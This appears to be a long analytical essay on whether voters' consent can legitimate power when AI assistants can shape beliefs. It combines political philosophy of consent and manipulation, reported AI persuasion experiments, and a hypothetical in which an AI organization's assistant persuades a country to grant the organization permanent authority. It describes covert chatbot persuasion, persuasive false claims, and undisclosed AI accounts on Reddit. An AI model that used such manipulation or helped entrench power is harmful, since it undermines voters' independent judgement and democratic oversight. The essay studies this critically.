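# Whether consent can legitimate power when AI can shape what people believe

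## What consent is meant to do, and what it assumes

Consent theories of government hold that a ruler has the right to rule only if the people have agreed to it. This became the leading account of rightful power in the seventeenth century, and politicians still appeal to it when they claim a mandate. It assumes that people form their own view of the ruler before they agree, though its early defenders rarely said so. Rulers have always tried to shape that view through sermons, newspapers and broadcasts. Artificial intelligence can also hold a separate conversation with every voter, for months, on behalf of whoever wants their approval. If the voters then approve, it is unclear whether their approval gives anyone the right to rule, and the answer depends on what consent is meant to do.

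### A power to change rights

A surgeon who cuts open a sleeping stranger commits a grave wrong, but the same incision is permissible if the patient agreed to it beforehand. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (2009) finds it close to magical that people can create and remove rights and obligations merely by deciding to. According to *Consent and Normativity*, hardly anyone disputes that valid consent has this power. Most of the difficulty lies in determining when consent is valid.

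Consent of this kind permits an operation whether or not the operation is a good idea. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would save a patient's life still needs the patient's agreement. If the patient agrees and the operation goes badly, the surgeon has not trespassed.

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) starts from people who are by nature free, equal and independent, and argues that none of them can come under another's political power "without his own consent". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, Locke thinks individuals already have authority over themselves and transfer it to a government by consenting. But they cannot transfer a right to override natural law, the moral rules that bind people before any government exists. A ruler who overrides it has no right to rule, whatever the people agreed to.

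Locke derives majority rule from individual consent. Everyone consents to form the community, and in doing so agrees to let the majority decide for it. He thinks requiring unanimity would be unworkable, since illness and business keep some people away from any assembly and those who attend disagree. On his theory, a majority can bind the minority only because the minority has already agreed to majority rule.

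### Legitimacy, belief in legitimacy, and the kinds of consent

"Legitimacy" has two meanings, and a ruler with effective means of persuasion has reason to confuse them. In the moral sense, legitimacy is a ruler's right to rule. The German sociologist Max Weber used the word for people's belief that their rulers have this right, which is more clearly called "perceived legitimacy". He traced the belief to tradition, the charisma of leaders and trust in legality, and he thought it made for a more stable order than self-interest or habit did. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy in a population. A ruler who wins over a doubtful population has raised perceived legitimacy by definition, but has not necessarily gained a right to rule.

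The political theorist David Beetham resists such a clean separation. He holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than people believing it is legitimate. If anything, this makes the problem worse, because a ruler who could change people's beliefs could also change the standard for judging the ruler's power.

Consent comes in several kinds. Actual consent is agreement that people give by word, vote or other deliberate sign. Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct, such as living in a country. Locke relied on tacit consent, and David Hume attacked him for it. Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under specified conditions. Immanuel Kant used it to test laws, asking whether everyone could have consented to them. Idealized consent is the hypothetical consent people would give if they were better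 informed or more rational. John Simmons, a contemporary follower of Locke, argues that only actual consent can give a particular state a right over particular people, and that hypothetical consent shows at most that having a state is good.

Others deny that legitimacy rests on consent. Hume observed that almost all states began in violence, so under a strict consent theory, nearly every government in history would be illegitimate. He proposed to justify authority by its benefits instead. Joseph Raz's "service conception" also doesn't require agreement. Raz argues that one party normally has authority over others if they would do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by working things out alone. If Hume or Raz is right, some governments could be legitimate even if consent fails.

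Either view helps a ruler with a doubtful mandate less than one might expect, because the ruler still has to show real benefit or real service, and a vote is at best evidence of that. Raz's condition also seems to be one that a ruler must keep meeting, so it is an awkward basis for power that is supposed to be permanent.

### The assumption of independence

A transfer requires two parties, so a buyer who guides the seller's hand to sign the deed has not bought the house. The same reasoning suggests that citizens' consent gives a government the right to rule only if the government did not itself produce the judgement behind that consent.

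Locke comes closest to stating this when he discusses conquerors. A conqueror can force a defeated people to promise obedience at sword point, but Locke says such promises do not bind them, just as a traveller who hands his purse to a thief with a pistol has not given it away. He adds that nobody can suppose a people to have consented until they are fully at liberty to choose. Thomas Hobbes had argued the opposite, that a promise to obey a threatening power founds a government as good as any other.

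Locke also considers a harder case than force, in which a ruler wins over the electors in advance, by "sollicitations, threats, promises, or otherwise", to fill the legislature with people who have already promised how to vote. He calls this a breach of trust, partly because people who vote before they have heard the debate and weighed the reasons on all sides cannot do what the community needs of them. The passage concerns elections under an existing government, and it does not separate persuasion from bribes and threats. Applying it to a ruler who makes people sincerely want him to have power is a natural extension of Locke. An important difference is that a voter whose mind has changed does not want anything back, whereas the thief's victim knows he would rather have kept the purse.

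Later writers have made this extension explicit. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, quotes the philosopher Assaf Sharon, who sees the problem with manipulated voters as a lack of real judgement rather than bad judgement, because their judgements "express no independent will".

Independence should not be taken to mean freedom from influence, however. A surgeon who explains an operation influences the patient's judgement, and the explanation improves the patient's consent. Every candidate for office tries to change voters' minds, and if that were enough to void consent, no election would ever have validly conferred office. The assumption of independence therefore has a definite meaning only once someone specifies which kinds of influence make a judgement the influencer's rather than the person's own.

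### Coercion, rational persuasion and manipulation

Coercion changes a person's options, as when a robber with a pistol makes it too dangerous to keep one's purse. Rational persuasion gives a person relevant reasons and evidence. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or misusing their judgement, but there is no agreed definition beyond that.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, apply the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation to what AI systems write. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to move people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to move them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. They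 concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. A conversation that runs for months would presumably contain many instances of both.

Noggle sorts definitions of political manipulation into five groups and finds problems with each. Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that manipulation is deceptive influence that turns people away from their "putative will", the choice they would otherwise have made. This definition fits lies and rhetorical tricks better than it fits the Daisy advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election. The advertisement showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Writers on the subject often treat it as a standard example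 of manipulation, yet it is hard to say what was deceptive about its appeal to fear.

Alan Ware, and more recently Daniel Susser and colleagues, define manipulation as influence that its targets do not notice or do not understand. This definition excludes manipulation done openly, as when a child nags for an ice cream and the parent gives in, knowing exactly what has happened.

Radim Bělohrad and Gregory Whitfield defend versions of the view that manipulative influence can be open, but the purpose behind it must be hidden. This fits Iago, who needs Othello to take him for a friend, but not teenagers who openly press a classmate to smoke, even though peer pressure is a standard example of manipulation. Whitfield sometimes makes the weaker claim that the manipulator's intentions need only be deniable. Noggle responds by asking to whom they must be deniable, and how plausible the denial must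 be.

Claudia Mills, James Fishkin, Keith Dowding and Noggle focus instead on the quality of the reasons. For Mills, a manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones and cares only whether they work. Fishkin asks whether people would accept the change in their views if they thought about it under good conditions. Dowding requires persuaders to offer the reasons that convinced them and to be willing to change their own minds. This approach is probably the most useful one for political persuasion, because it can distinguish Churchill's wartime speeches from a scare campaign even though both stir emotions. But it fails for gerrymandering, because a party that redraws electoral districts to its own advantage offers no reasons to assess.

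William Riker's account of manipulation fits cases like gerrymandering, where people win by arranging the situation without changing anyone's mind. In one of his examples, the chairperson of an aviation club arranges the order of votes on which planes to lease so that his own favourite wins. Riker saw nothing wrong with this, because different voting orders gave different winners, so no order was neutral and the club had no settled will for the chairperson to override. Noggle finds this defence less convincing when Riker extends it to gerrymandering. Even in the club's case, if this sort of manipulation wrongs nobody, it is hard to see why calling it manipulation is an accusation.

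AI adds a difficulty because several of these definitions depend on what the manipulator intends or believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes an algorithm that tries out variations of content and keeps those that increase a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The algorithm may settle on tactics that would plainly be manipulation if a person had chosen them, even though neither it nor its designers intended to manipulate anyone. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. Michael Klenk offers the more attractive option of defining manipulation as influence by someone who does not care whether the method shows people real reasons. A designer who optimizes for votes and never checks how the system wins them fits that definition.

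No definition of manipulation is generally accepted. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that none will be, because there is no boundary between manipulation and ordinary influence, only a gradual change from one to the other. Without an accepted definition, Anne Barnhill's suggestion seems sensible. She proposes that, for many practical purposes, we identify the particular feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem.

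### The charter vote

In a hypothetical case, an organization that controls the world's strongest AI asks a country to approve a charter giving the organization permanent authority over the country. At first, 46% of voters favour the charter and 54% oppose it. The organization's assistant, which most people already use for other things, then talks with voters about the charter for several months. Nobody threatens anyone, and officials count the ballots honestly. 52% vote to approve the charter.

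Suppose also that the assistant tells every voter who runs it and which result it is working for, and that everything it says is true. Goodin could not then object that it deceives voters, nor Bělohrad that it hides its purpose. Ware might still object if the assistant has tested thousands of phrasings and voters cannot tell why the one they received worked on them. Dowding would ask whether the organization wants the charter for the same reasons the assistant gave voters. If the assistant told farmers about crop insurance and pensioners about home care, while the organization simply wanted to be secure from rivals, the persuasion would fail his test even though every sentence was true. A student of Riker would set the conversations aside and ask who wrote the ballot question and why permanent authority was the only kind it offered.

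The 52% vote shows that the charter had some perceived legitimacy on the day, since more voters approved of it than did not. It is also actual consent, which Simmons requires. For Locke, it still would not be enough to create a right to rule. The 48% are bound only if they had earlier agreed to let a majority decide this kind of question, and agreeing to majority votes on laws and taxes does not obviously mean agreeing that a majority may permanently hand over the whole country. Locke also denies that parents can give up their children's liberty, which is a problem for any permanent transfer of power.

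If the same people voted throughout, at least six in every hundred moved from opposing the charter to supporting it, and they make up about one in nine of the votes in favour. Without those six, the charter would have lost by 46 to 48. So the result depends on them, even though most of the charter's supporters may have wanted it before the assistant said anything. We could say the organization produced those six votes only if we knew that the assistant changed those voters' minds, and how. The figures do not show this, and over several months people also talk to their neighbours, read the news and think again.

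## How far AI has been shown to change political opinions

To measure how much AI changes political opinions, researchers randomly assign some people to talk with a persuasive chatbot and compare them with the other participants. Election results can't be used to measure this because nobody knows how the same people would have voted without AI. In several such experiments, one conversation moved political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and AI was more persuasive than skilled humans. There is less evidence from outside experiments, and it suggests a much smaller effect.

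### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered each experiment, filing their plans before collecting any data. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text with a stranger for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The stranger was either a person or a leading AI model, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups.

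The researchers looked for people who could persuade better than AI. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 members of the public tried to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policies they expected to argue best, and paid them for about eight hours of research. Another 19 recruits were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The best performer in each of these groups won £1,000.

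AI moved opinions by about 13 points, and every group of humans fell short of that:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row shows results for 43 of the debaters after two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. In these sessions they could practise against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they used more facts and wrote longer messages, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people who competed in the first two experiments beat AI's average by more than chance could explain.

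If "superhuman persuasion" means changing minds more effectively than the most skilled humans do in the same setting, these results are good evidence of it, but only in one setting. Strangers talked by text, and the participants had agreed to take part for pay. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test politicians or experienced salespeople, and they point out that a message from a friend or a doctor may carry weight that a stranger's message does not.

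AI's lead also depended on writing longer messages faster. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by less than 7. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that such small gifts may not tell us much about real donations. They may tell us even less about votes on who should govern.

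### Voters in three elections

In December 2025, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* with voters in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. A chatbot argued for one side or the other, and the researchers measured how participants' opinions and voting intentions changed, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

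The effects differed a good deal by country. PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen* reports that, among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The shifts were around 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The American conversations lasted about six minutes. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* says the 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

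Rand also reported in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote if the election were held that day, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. He added that intentions are not the same as votes. The U.S. figure may be lower because Americans had already heard nearly everything about Trump. Opinions about a charter giving an organization permanent authority might be easier to change, because the charter would be new to everybody.

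### Facts, true and false

An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), appeared in *Science* at the same time and examined what causes these effects. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message by the same AI model. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that the researchers tested 19 models on several hundred issues. Models were more persuasive when they had extra training in persuasion or were told to use many facts, but tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and background made little difference. That last result is somewhat surprising, because much public worry has centred on personalized messages.

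The later experiments support this explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed AI down, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. In the first two experiments, the average number of such claims accounted for almost 90% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the groups of humans and AI models.

Whether the claims were true didn't seem to matter much. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up, and false claims left them feeling as well informed as true ones did. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the chatbots in the *Science* study became less accurate the harder they pushed.

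In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated the models that promoted the theory higher on trust and helpfulness. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theory, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief. Whoever writes a model's instructions therefore has a great deal of control over whether its audience ends up better or worse informed.

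These findings make it hard to say whether AI wins people over by rational persuasion or by manipulation, even when a chatbot looks rational because it offers 37 facts. Hackenburg and colleagues list three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about. Both would be fairly ordinary ways of giving reasons. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. An organization that relied on this would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as manipulation.

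Rand warns that arguments made of true claims can still mislead by leaving things out. An assistant that told voters only true things about the charter could easily mislead them this way.

Chatbots can also persuade people without instructions to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research by Yousefi and Madsen on how general-purpose chatbots shape political attitudes when nobody has told them to. Hundreds of millions of people talk with such chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so an organization might unintentionally influence opinion through its chatbot's ordinary answers.

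### How long the effect lasts

Much of the effect fades within a month. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after that time. For the two December papers, Rand put the remaining share at about half in Britain and a third in the United States. He noted that effects lasting even a month are comparatively rare in social science.

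Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, asking their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Of the people in the first three experiments, 2,782 answered. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after about four and a half months.

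It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, and none of these experiments was designed to find out. The answer matters a great deal for an assistant that people use every day.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday conditions. He preregistered a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group had a version that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

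Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread), while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Kalla equates these effects to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. He concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots "cannot force users into overt persuasion".

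Kalla's result does not contradict the laboratory findings, since his open conversation worked very well. He also co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), in which leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 responses. He objects to generalizing from those experiments to real politics.

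AI-generated advertisements do not seem to have swayed the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, spending on them rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of this money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if the advertisements had changed minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

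This is weak evidence about persuasion by AI assistants. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. A video of one's opponents inside a Trojan horse is also very different from a 14-minute conversation full of facts. The advertisements may have failed simply because they were bad, since researchers and strategists thought many of them too absurd to believe.

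The campaigns that used chatbots to text with voters are a better comparison. Tadepalli reports that one such campaign got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters it texted. He thinks this explains most of the gap between experimental and real-world results, because participants in an experiment, unlike voters, have already agreed to pay attention. Simon also thinks it is difficult to get people's attention, though he considers it even harder to change a view someone already holds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research in this field measures attitude change in people who are made to see the material. The cost of reaching people also removes much of AI's advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared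 with $100 for traditional methods.

Some evidence points the other way. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes a University of Zurich experiment in which 34 undisclosed AI accounts argued with people on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Linch reports that these accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. He also suspects that experiments understate what AI can do, since researchers hold it to ethical rules that an unscrupulous campaign would ignore, and the Zurich accounts lied freely about who they were. Even so, he guesses that AI's persuasive ability, in a broad sense, is between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's. People go to r/ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their views, so the AI accounts had a willing audience, which fits Tadepalli's explanation quite well.

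### When people cannot avoid the conversation

Kalla's reassuring conclusion depends on people being free to avoid overt persuasion. A campaign that texts strangers can't stop them from ignoring it. But an organization that runs the assistant people use to renew their driving licences and book medical appointments could require a short conversation about the charter first. A milder option would be to have the assistant raise the subject every morning.

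The organization might not need to do either. Kalla's stealth chatbot argued only when the economic policy came up, so its effect may have been tiny because hidden arguments are weak, or just because people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy. In the months before a vote on permanent authority, people would ask about the charter without being prompted. Many would ask the assistant they already used for other things, which would give the organization the attention that campaigns struggle to get.

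Control over the other channels would matter too. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites many studies of the power of repetition, and more recent research that followed people over time, supporting the idea that media can influence attitudes in the long run. A ruler who could also keep rival assistants out of the country could repeat a message without those assistants contradicting it.

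On the other hand, people forced to sit through a sales pitch for their own government might resist it, whereas the participants in these experiments volunteered and were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not choose such conversations may respond differently. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also presents evidence that disclosing an intent to persuade makes a chatbot less persuasive, so the organization might have less influence if it were open about its aims. There are therefore reasons to think that a ruler could do much better than Kalla's 1 point, but nobody has shown that compulsion would produce his 21 points.

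### The sum for the charter vote

Support for the charter starts at 46%, with 54% opposed. Applying Kalla's results to these figures depends on what the 21 points measure, which is a difference between groups in the share of people giving a certain answer, converted from a shift in attitudes. They show net movement on one economic policy, not how many individuals changed sides. If everyone in the experiment started out against the position the chatbot argued for, 21 points corresponds to about 21 in every hundred opponents switching.

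If half of the charter's opponents (27% of voters) each have one open conversation with the assistant and 21% of them switch, support rises by 5.7 points to 51.7% and the charter passes. Stealth persuasion of all the opponents adds only 0.5 points if 1% of them switch. Together, the two would bring support to about 52%, the result in the example. To win a bare majority through open conversation alone, the organization would need to reach a little over a third of its opponents.

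Small changes to the assumptions reverse the outcome:

| Assumption | Change (points) | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth persuasion of all opponents | +0.5 | 46.5% |
| One open conversation with half of the opponents | +5.7 | 51.7% |
| The same, a month before the vote, with 40% of the effect left | +2.3 | 48.3% |
| The same just before the vote, while an equally good rival AI talks with half of the supporters | +0.8 | 46.8% |
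| One open conversation with the 1.7% of opponents who answer a text | +0.2 | 46.2% |

The fourth row shows how much the organization would gain from being the only one with a persuasive assistant. Against an equal rival, it would win over 5.7% of voters and lose 4.8%. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the companies that build these systems could also favor one side by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for, even if both sides had equal access.

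The calculation also assumes that everyone votes, including the people who switch, and that those people vote as they told the assistant they would. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier findings that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. People might also hold firmer views about who should rule them than about an economic policy. If only one in 25 of the opponents who had the conversation switched, as in Rand's American figures, support would reach 47.1% and the charter would fail.

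The fading of the effect helps the opponents only if it happens before the vote. If the effect faded afterwards as it did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, support would be back below 47% within ten months, but the authority voters approved would be permanent.

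## How consent is manufactured, from the press to AI assistants

Manufactured consent is approval produced through organized control over what people hear and how it is framed. It doesn't require arguing with every voter, because voters already rely on other people for most of what they know about politics. The theory developed around newspapers, but much of it also applies to AI assistants.

### Pictures of the world

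The American journalist Walter Lippmann begins *Public Opinion* (1922) on an island where English, French and German residents got their news from a mail steamer that came every sixty days. In September 1914 they learned that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks. They had gone on treating each other as friends in that time, and better reasoning would not have corrected their mistake. Lippmann argued that people act on the picture of the world in their heads, and that they rely on others for most of what it contains beyond their own experience. Whoever supplies the picture can therefore change what people agree to without interfering with how they reason.

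Lippmann thought that "the manufacture of consent" was an old practice, and that by the 1920s it had become "a self-conscious art and a regular organ of popular government". He also wrote that the common interests of a large society could be "managed only by a specialized class". In *The Propaganda Model*, the economist Edward Herman (2003) quotes this as though the specialized class were supposed to manage the masses, which is harsher than what Lippmann wrote.

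Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations industry, defended the deliberate shaping of public opinion in *Propaganda* (1928). He argued that nobody has time to study every public question, so people have agreed to let others sift the facts and narrow the choices for them. He thought competition between persuaders made this tolerable, and in a 1947 essay he presented "the engineering of consent" as an exercise of the freedom to persuade. His defence is weak where one persuader has no serious rival. It also relies on people having already agreed to this arrangement, and Bernays does not say when they did.

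The economist Joseph Schumpeter went further in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), claiming that the will of the people is a product of the political process and does not drive it. He argued that politicians manufacture this will much as advertisers manufacture demand, except that a smoker can tell a bad cigarette by smoking it, while a voter can seldom test a policy so clearly. He therefore redefined democracy as a system in which leaders compete for votes to gain the power to decide.

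If he is right, then contrary to consent theories, an election does not transfer authority from people who had already made up their minds. It still lets voters replace their leaders. Approving a permanent charter would end the competition for leadership, so Schumpeter's theory would not help the organization much either.

### The propaganda model

Bernays wrote about publicists who set out to change opinion. *Manufacturing Consent* (Herman and Chomsky, 1988) argues that privately owned American news media serve the interests of government and business even though nobody directs them to. Its "propaganda model" attributes this to five filters that news has to pass through.

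The ownership filter works through cost. In 1837 it took less than £1,000 to establish a profitable national weekly in Britain, but the *Sunday Express*, launched in 1918, spent over £2 million before it broke even. Rising costs destroyed the radical working-class press, which had survived prosecutions and special taxes, and after that only the wealthy could own a newspaper with a large readership.

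Newspapers depend on advertisers, who want a supportive setting for their advertisements, so a paper that attacks business in general will probably earn less. Reporters also depend on sources such as governments and large firms, which steadily supply cheap material that editors treat as credible. "Flak" means complaints, lawsuits and threats to withdraw advertising or broadcasting licences, which make some stories expensive to run. The fifth filter was anticommunism, a shared ideology that editors used to judge which governments deserved suspicion. Herman later thought that faith in markets had made up for its decline.

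Journalists can produce slanted coverage without conspiring, even when they act with complete integrity, because they share assumptions, accept official statements too readily or fear reprisals.

To show the filters' effect, Herman compares two crackdowns on trade unions in the early 1980s. The American media condemned the Polish government's treatment of the Solidarity union at length, but showed little interest when Turkey's military government treated unions just as brutally. Poland's government had Soviet support, while Washington and American business liked the Turkish generals' anticommunism and open economy. Herman adds that the media lost interest in Polish workers once they were struggling against a pro-Western government. This last comparison is stronger evidence, since the workers were Polish both times but their political usefulness had changed. Ordinary news judgment could also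 explain the difference, because Solidarity was the first independent union in the Soviet bloc and the later disputes had no such novelty.

### Do audiences believe it?

Critics pointed out that much of the public went on opposing American policy in Central America in the 1980s despite the coverage. Herman replied that the model describes how the media behave, not what effects they have. By the critics' logic, he said, *Pravda* would not have been a propaganda newspaper, because many Soviet citizens didn't believe it.

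This is a fair answer, but the title of the 1988 book, *Manufacturing Consent*, still goes further than the model supports, because slanted coverage does not show that anyone's consent was manufactured. Herman describes the system's power as an ability to unite elites, to confuse the public or leave it apathetic, and "to give the appearance of democratic consent". If so, the public often has not agreed to anything, and a government that claims to have its consent is mistaken.

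Another objection is that the model is hard to falsify. Mills, in *The Legacy of Edward Herman*, notes a lack of evidence that the five filters cause the coverage. In *The Propaganda Model and Black Boxes?* (2018), Klaehn, Godler and colleagues debate whether researchers need to observe the filters in operation. Herman thinks asking journalists about their motives would be useless, because they may not notice biases they have absorbed. He calls the model a first approximation that may not apply in some cases, and challenges his critics to produce a better model.

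Herman's own treatment of Central America strengthens the objection. The model implies fairly open debate when elites disagree, as they did over policy there. Herman says the media were even more subservient than the model might have suggested, yet he counts the case as a success for the model. The paired comparisons are easier to test, because equal coverage of similar events would count against the model if researchers chose the pairs before looking at the coverage.

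### When an assistant answers the question

Most of the filters would still operate if people asked an AI assistant about politics instead of reading newspapers. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so the ownership filter is at least as strong. Assistants also depend on sources, because they learn from text that people wrote and often search the web before answering. Flak may work better, since a government can pressure one company instead of many newsrooms. Advertising matters only if advertisers pay for the assistant. A shared ideology can enter through the training text or the people who judge which answers are good.

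Herman and Chomsky thought the press could manufacture consent without anyone giving orders. The largest change with AI assistants is that developers can now give such orders. Developers choose what text a model learns from and which answers to reward during training. They can also write system instructions, which the model receives before the user's question and which users usually don't see. A newspaper owner who wants a new position on the charter has to get it past editors and reporters, some of whom may refuse or tell a rival paper. A developer can put the same position into every conversation by changing one paragraph of instructions, and few employees need to know.

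Conversations with an assistant are also private. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) points out that a newspaper looks the same to every reader, whereas generative AI can adapt propaganda to each person's location, personality and past behaviour. This may add less to persuasion than the paper suggests, since tailoring made little difference in the experiments reported in *Science*, but it also makes the propaganda harder to detect. Anyone could check Herman's claims about Poland and Turkey by reading back issues. Researchers can run a better-controlled test on an assistant by asking it about two similar crackdowns a thousand times, but they still won't learn what it told a pensioner who has used it every day for two years.

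### What campaigns did in 2026

Several American campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI agents to text with voters. CBS News reports that the campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and website, and the agent discusses only that material. This restriction is partly a safeguard against invented claims, but it also means that the campaign supplies all the information a voter gets in the conversation.

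Unlike a newspaper, a campaign's chatbot also collects information from its audience. One vendor, Convos.ai, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (eager to work for the campaign), and campaigns can read the full conversations. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political sent more than 3 million texts and had about 35,000 conversations, trained an agent in "deep canvassing", a technique built on long, sympathetic listening. He says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply keep talking for at least an hour. One woman told the agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone. The agent had identified itself as a digital assistant, but most states do not require this disclosure. Santalucia sells the service, so his figures may overstate its success, but if people confide in a campaign's chatbot, they would presumably tell far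 more to an assistant they already trust.

Other candidates tried to influence chatbots they did not control. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* reports that Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that helps people run for office, built a system to track chatbots' answers to voters about its candidates. When voters asked about a race for a Denver-area transit board, the chatbots seemed to have no information about the office. The candidate posted his profile on Ballotpedia, an election information website, and got his opponents listed too so that the site would include the race. Consultants also advise candidates to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use to train AI models.

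The transit candidate probably left voters better informed, and it would be odd to call this manipulation. He also used the sourcing filter to his advantage, though Herman and Chomsky expected it to favour governments and large companies. The same method would work for someone who filled those sites with falsehoods. But it works only while the assistant's owner lets outside sources influence the answers. The organization behind the charter could instruct its assistant to ignore its opponents' websites.

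AI propaganda does not have to hide its origin. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, to protect their reputations and avoid legal trouble, and frequently used it to praise a candidate, whereas the researchers had expected fake videos attacking candidates. In Taiwan, the people who monitored propaganda worried more about attempts to make certain opinions look more common than they were. One technique is to have AI reword a message many times so that it seems to come from many different people. Even if every version is true, this can mislead readers about what the people around them think.

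### How much opinion a ruler would buy

Persuasion costs money, so a ruler has to decide how much to buy. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this choice. In each period an elite wants one of two policies, 0 or 1, and its preference may change in the next period. A share *p* of the public supports policy 1. Policy 1 passes if *p* is above one half, policy 0 passes if *p* is below one half, and the elite chooses if *p* is exactly one half. The elite gains *H* when the policy it wants passes. Before each vote it can move support from *p* to *p′* at a cost *c*(*p′* − *p*), and each extra point costs more than the one before.

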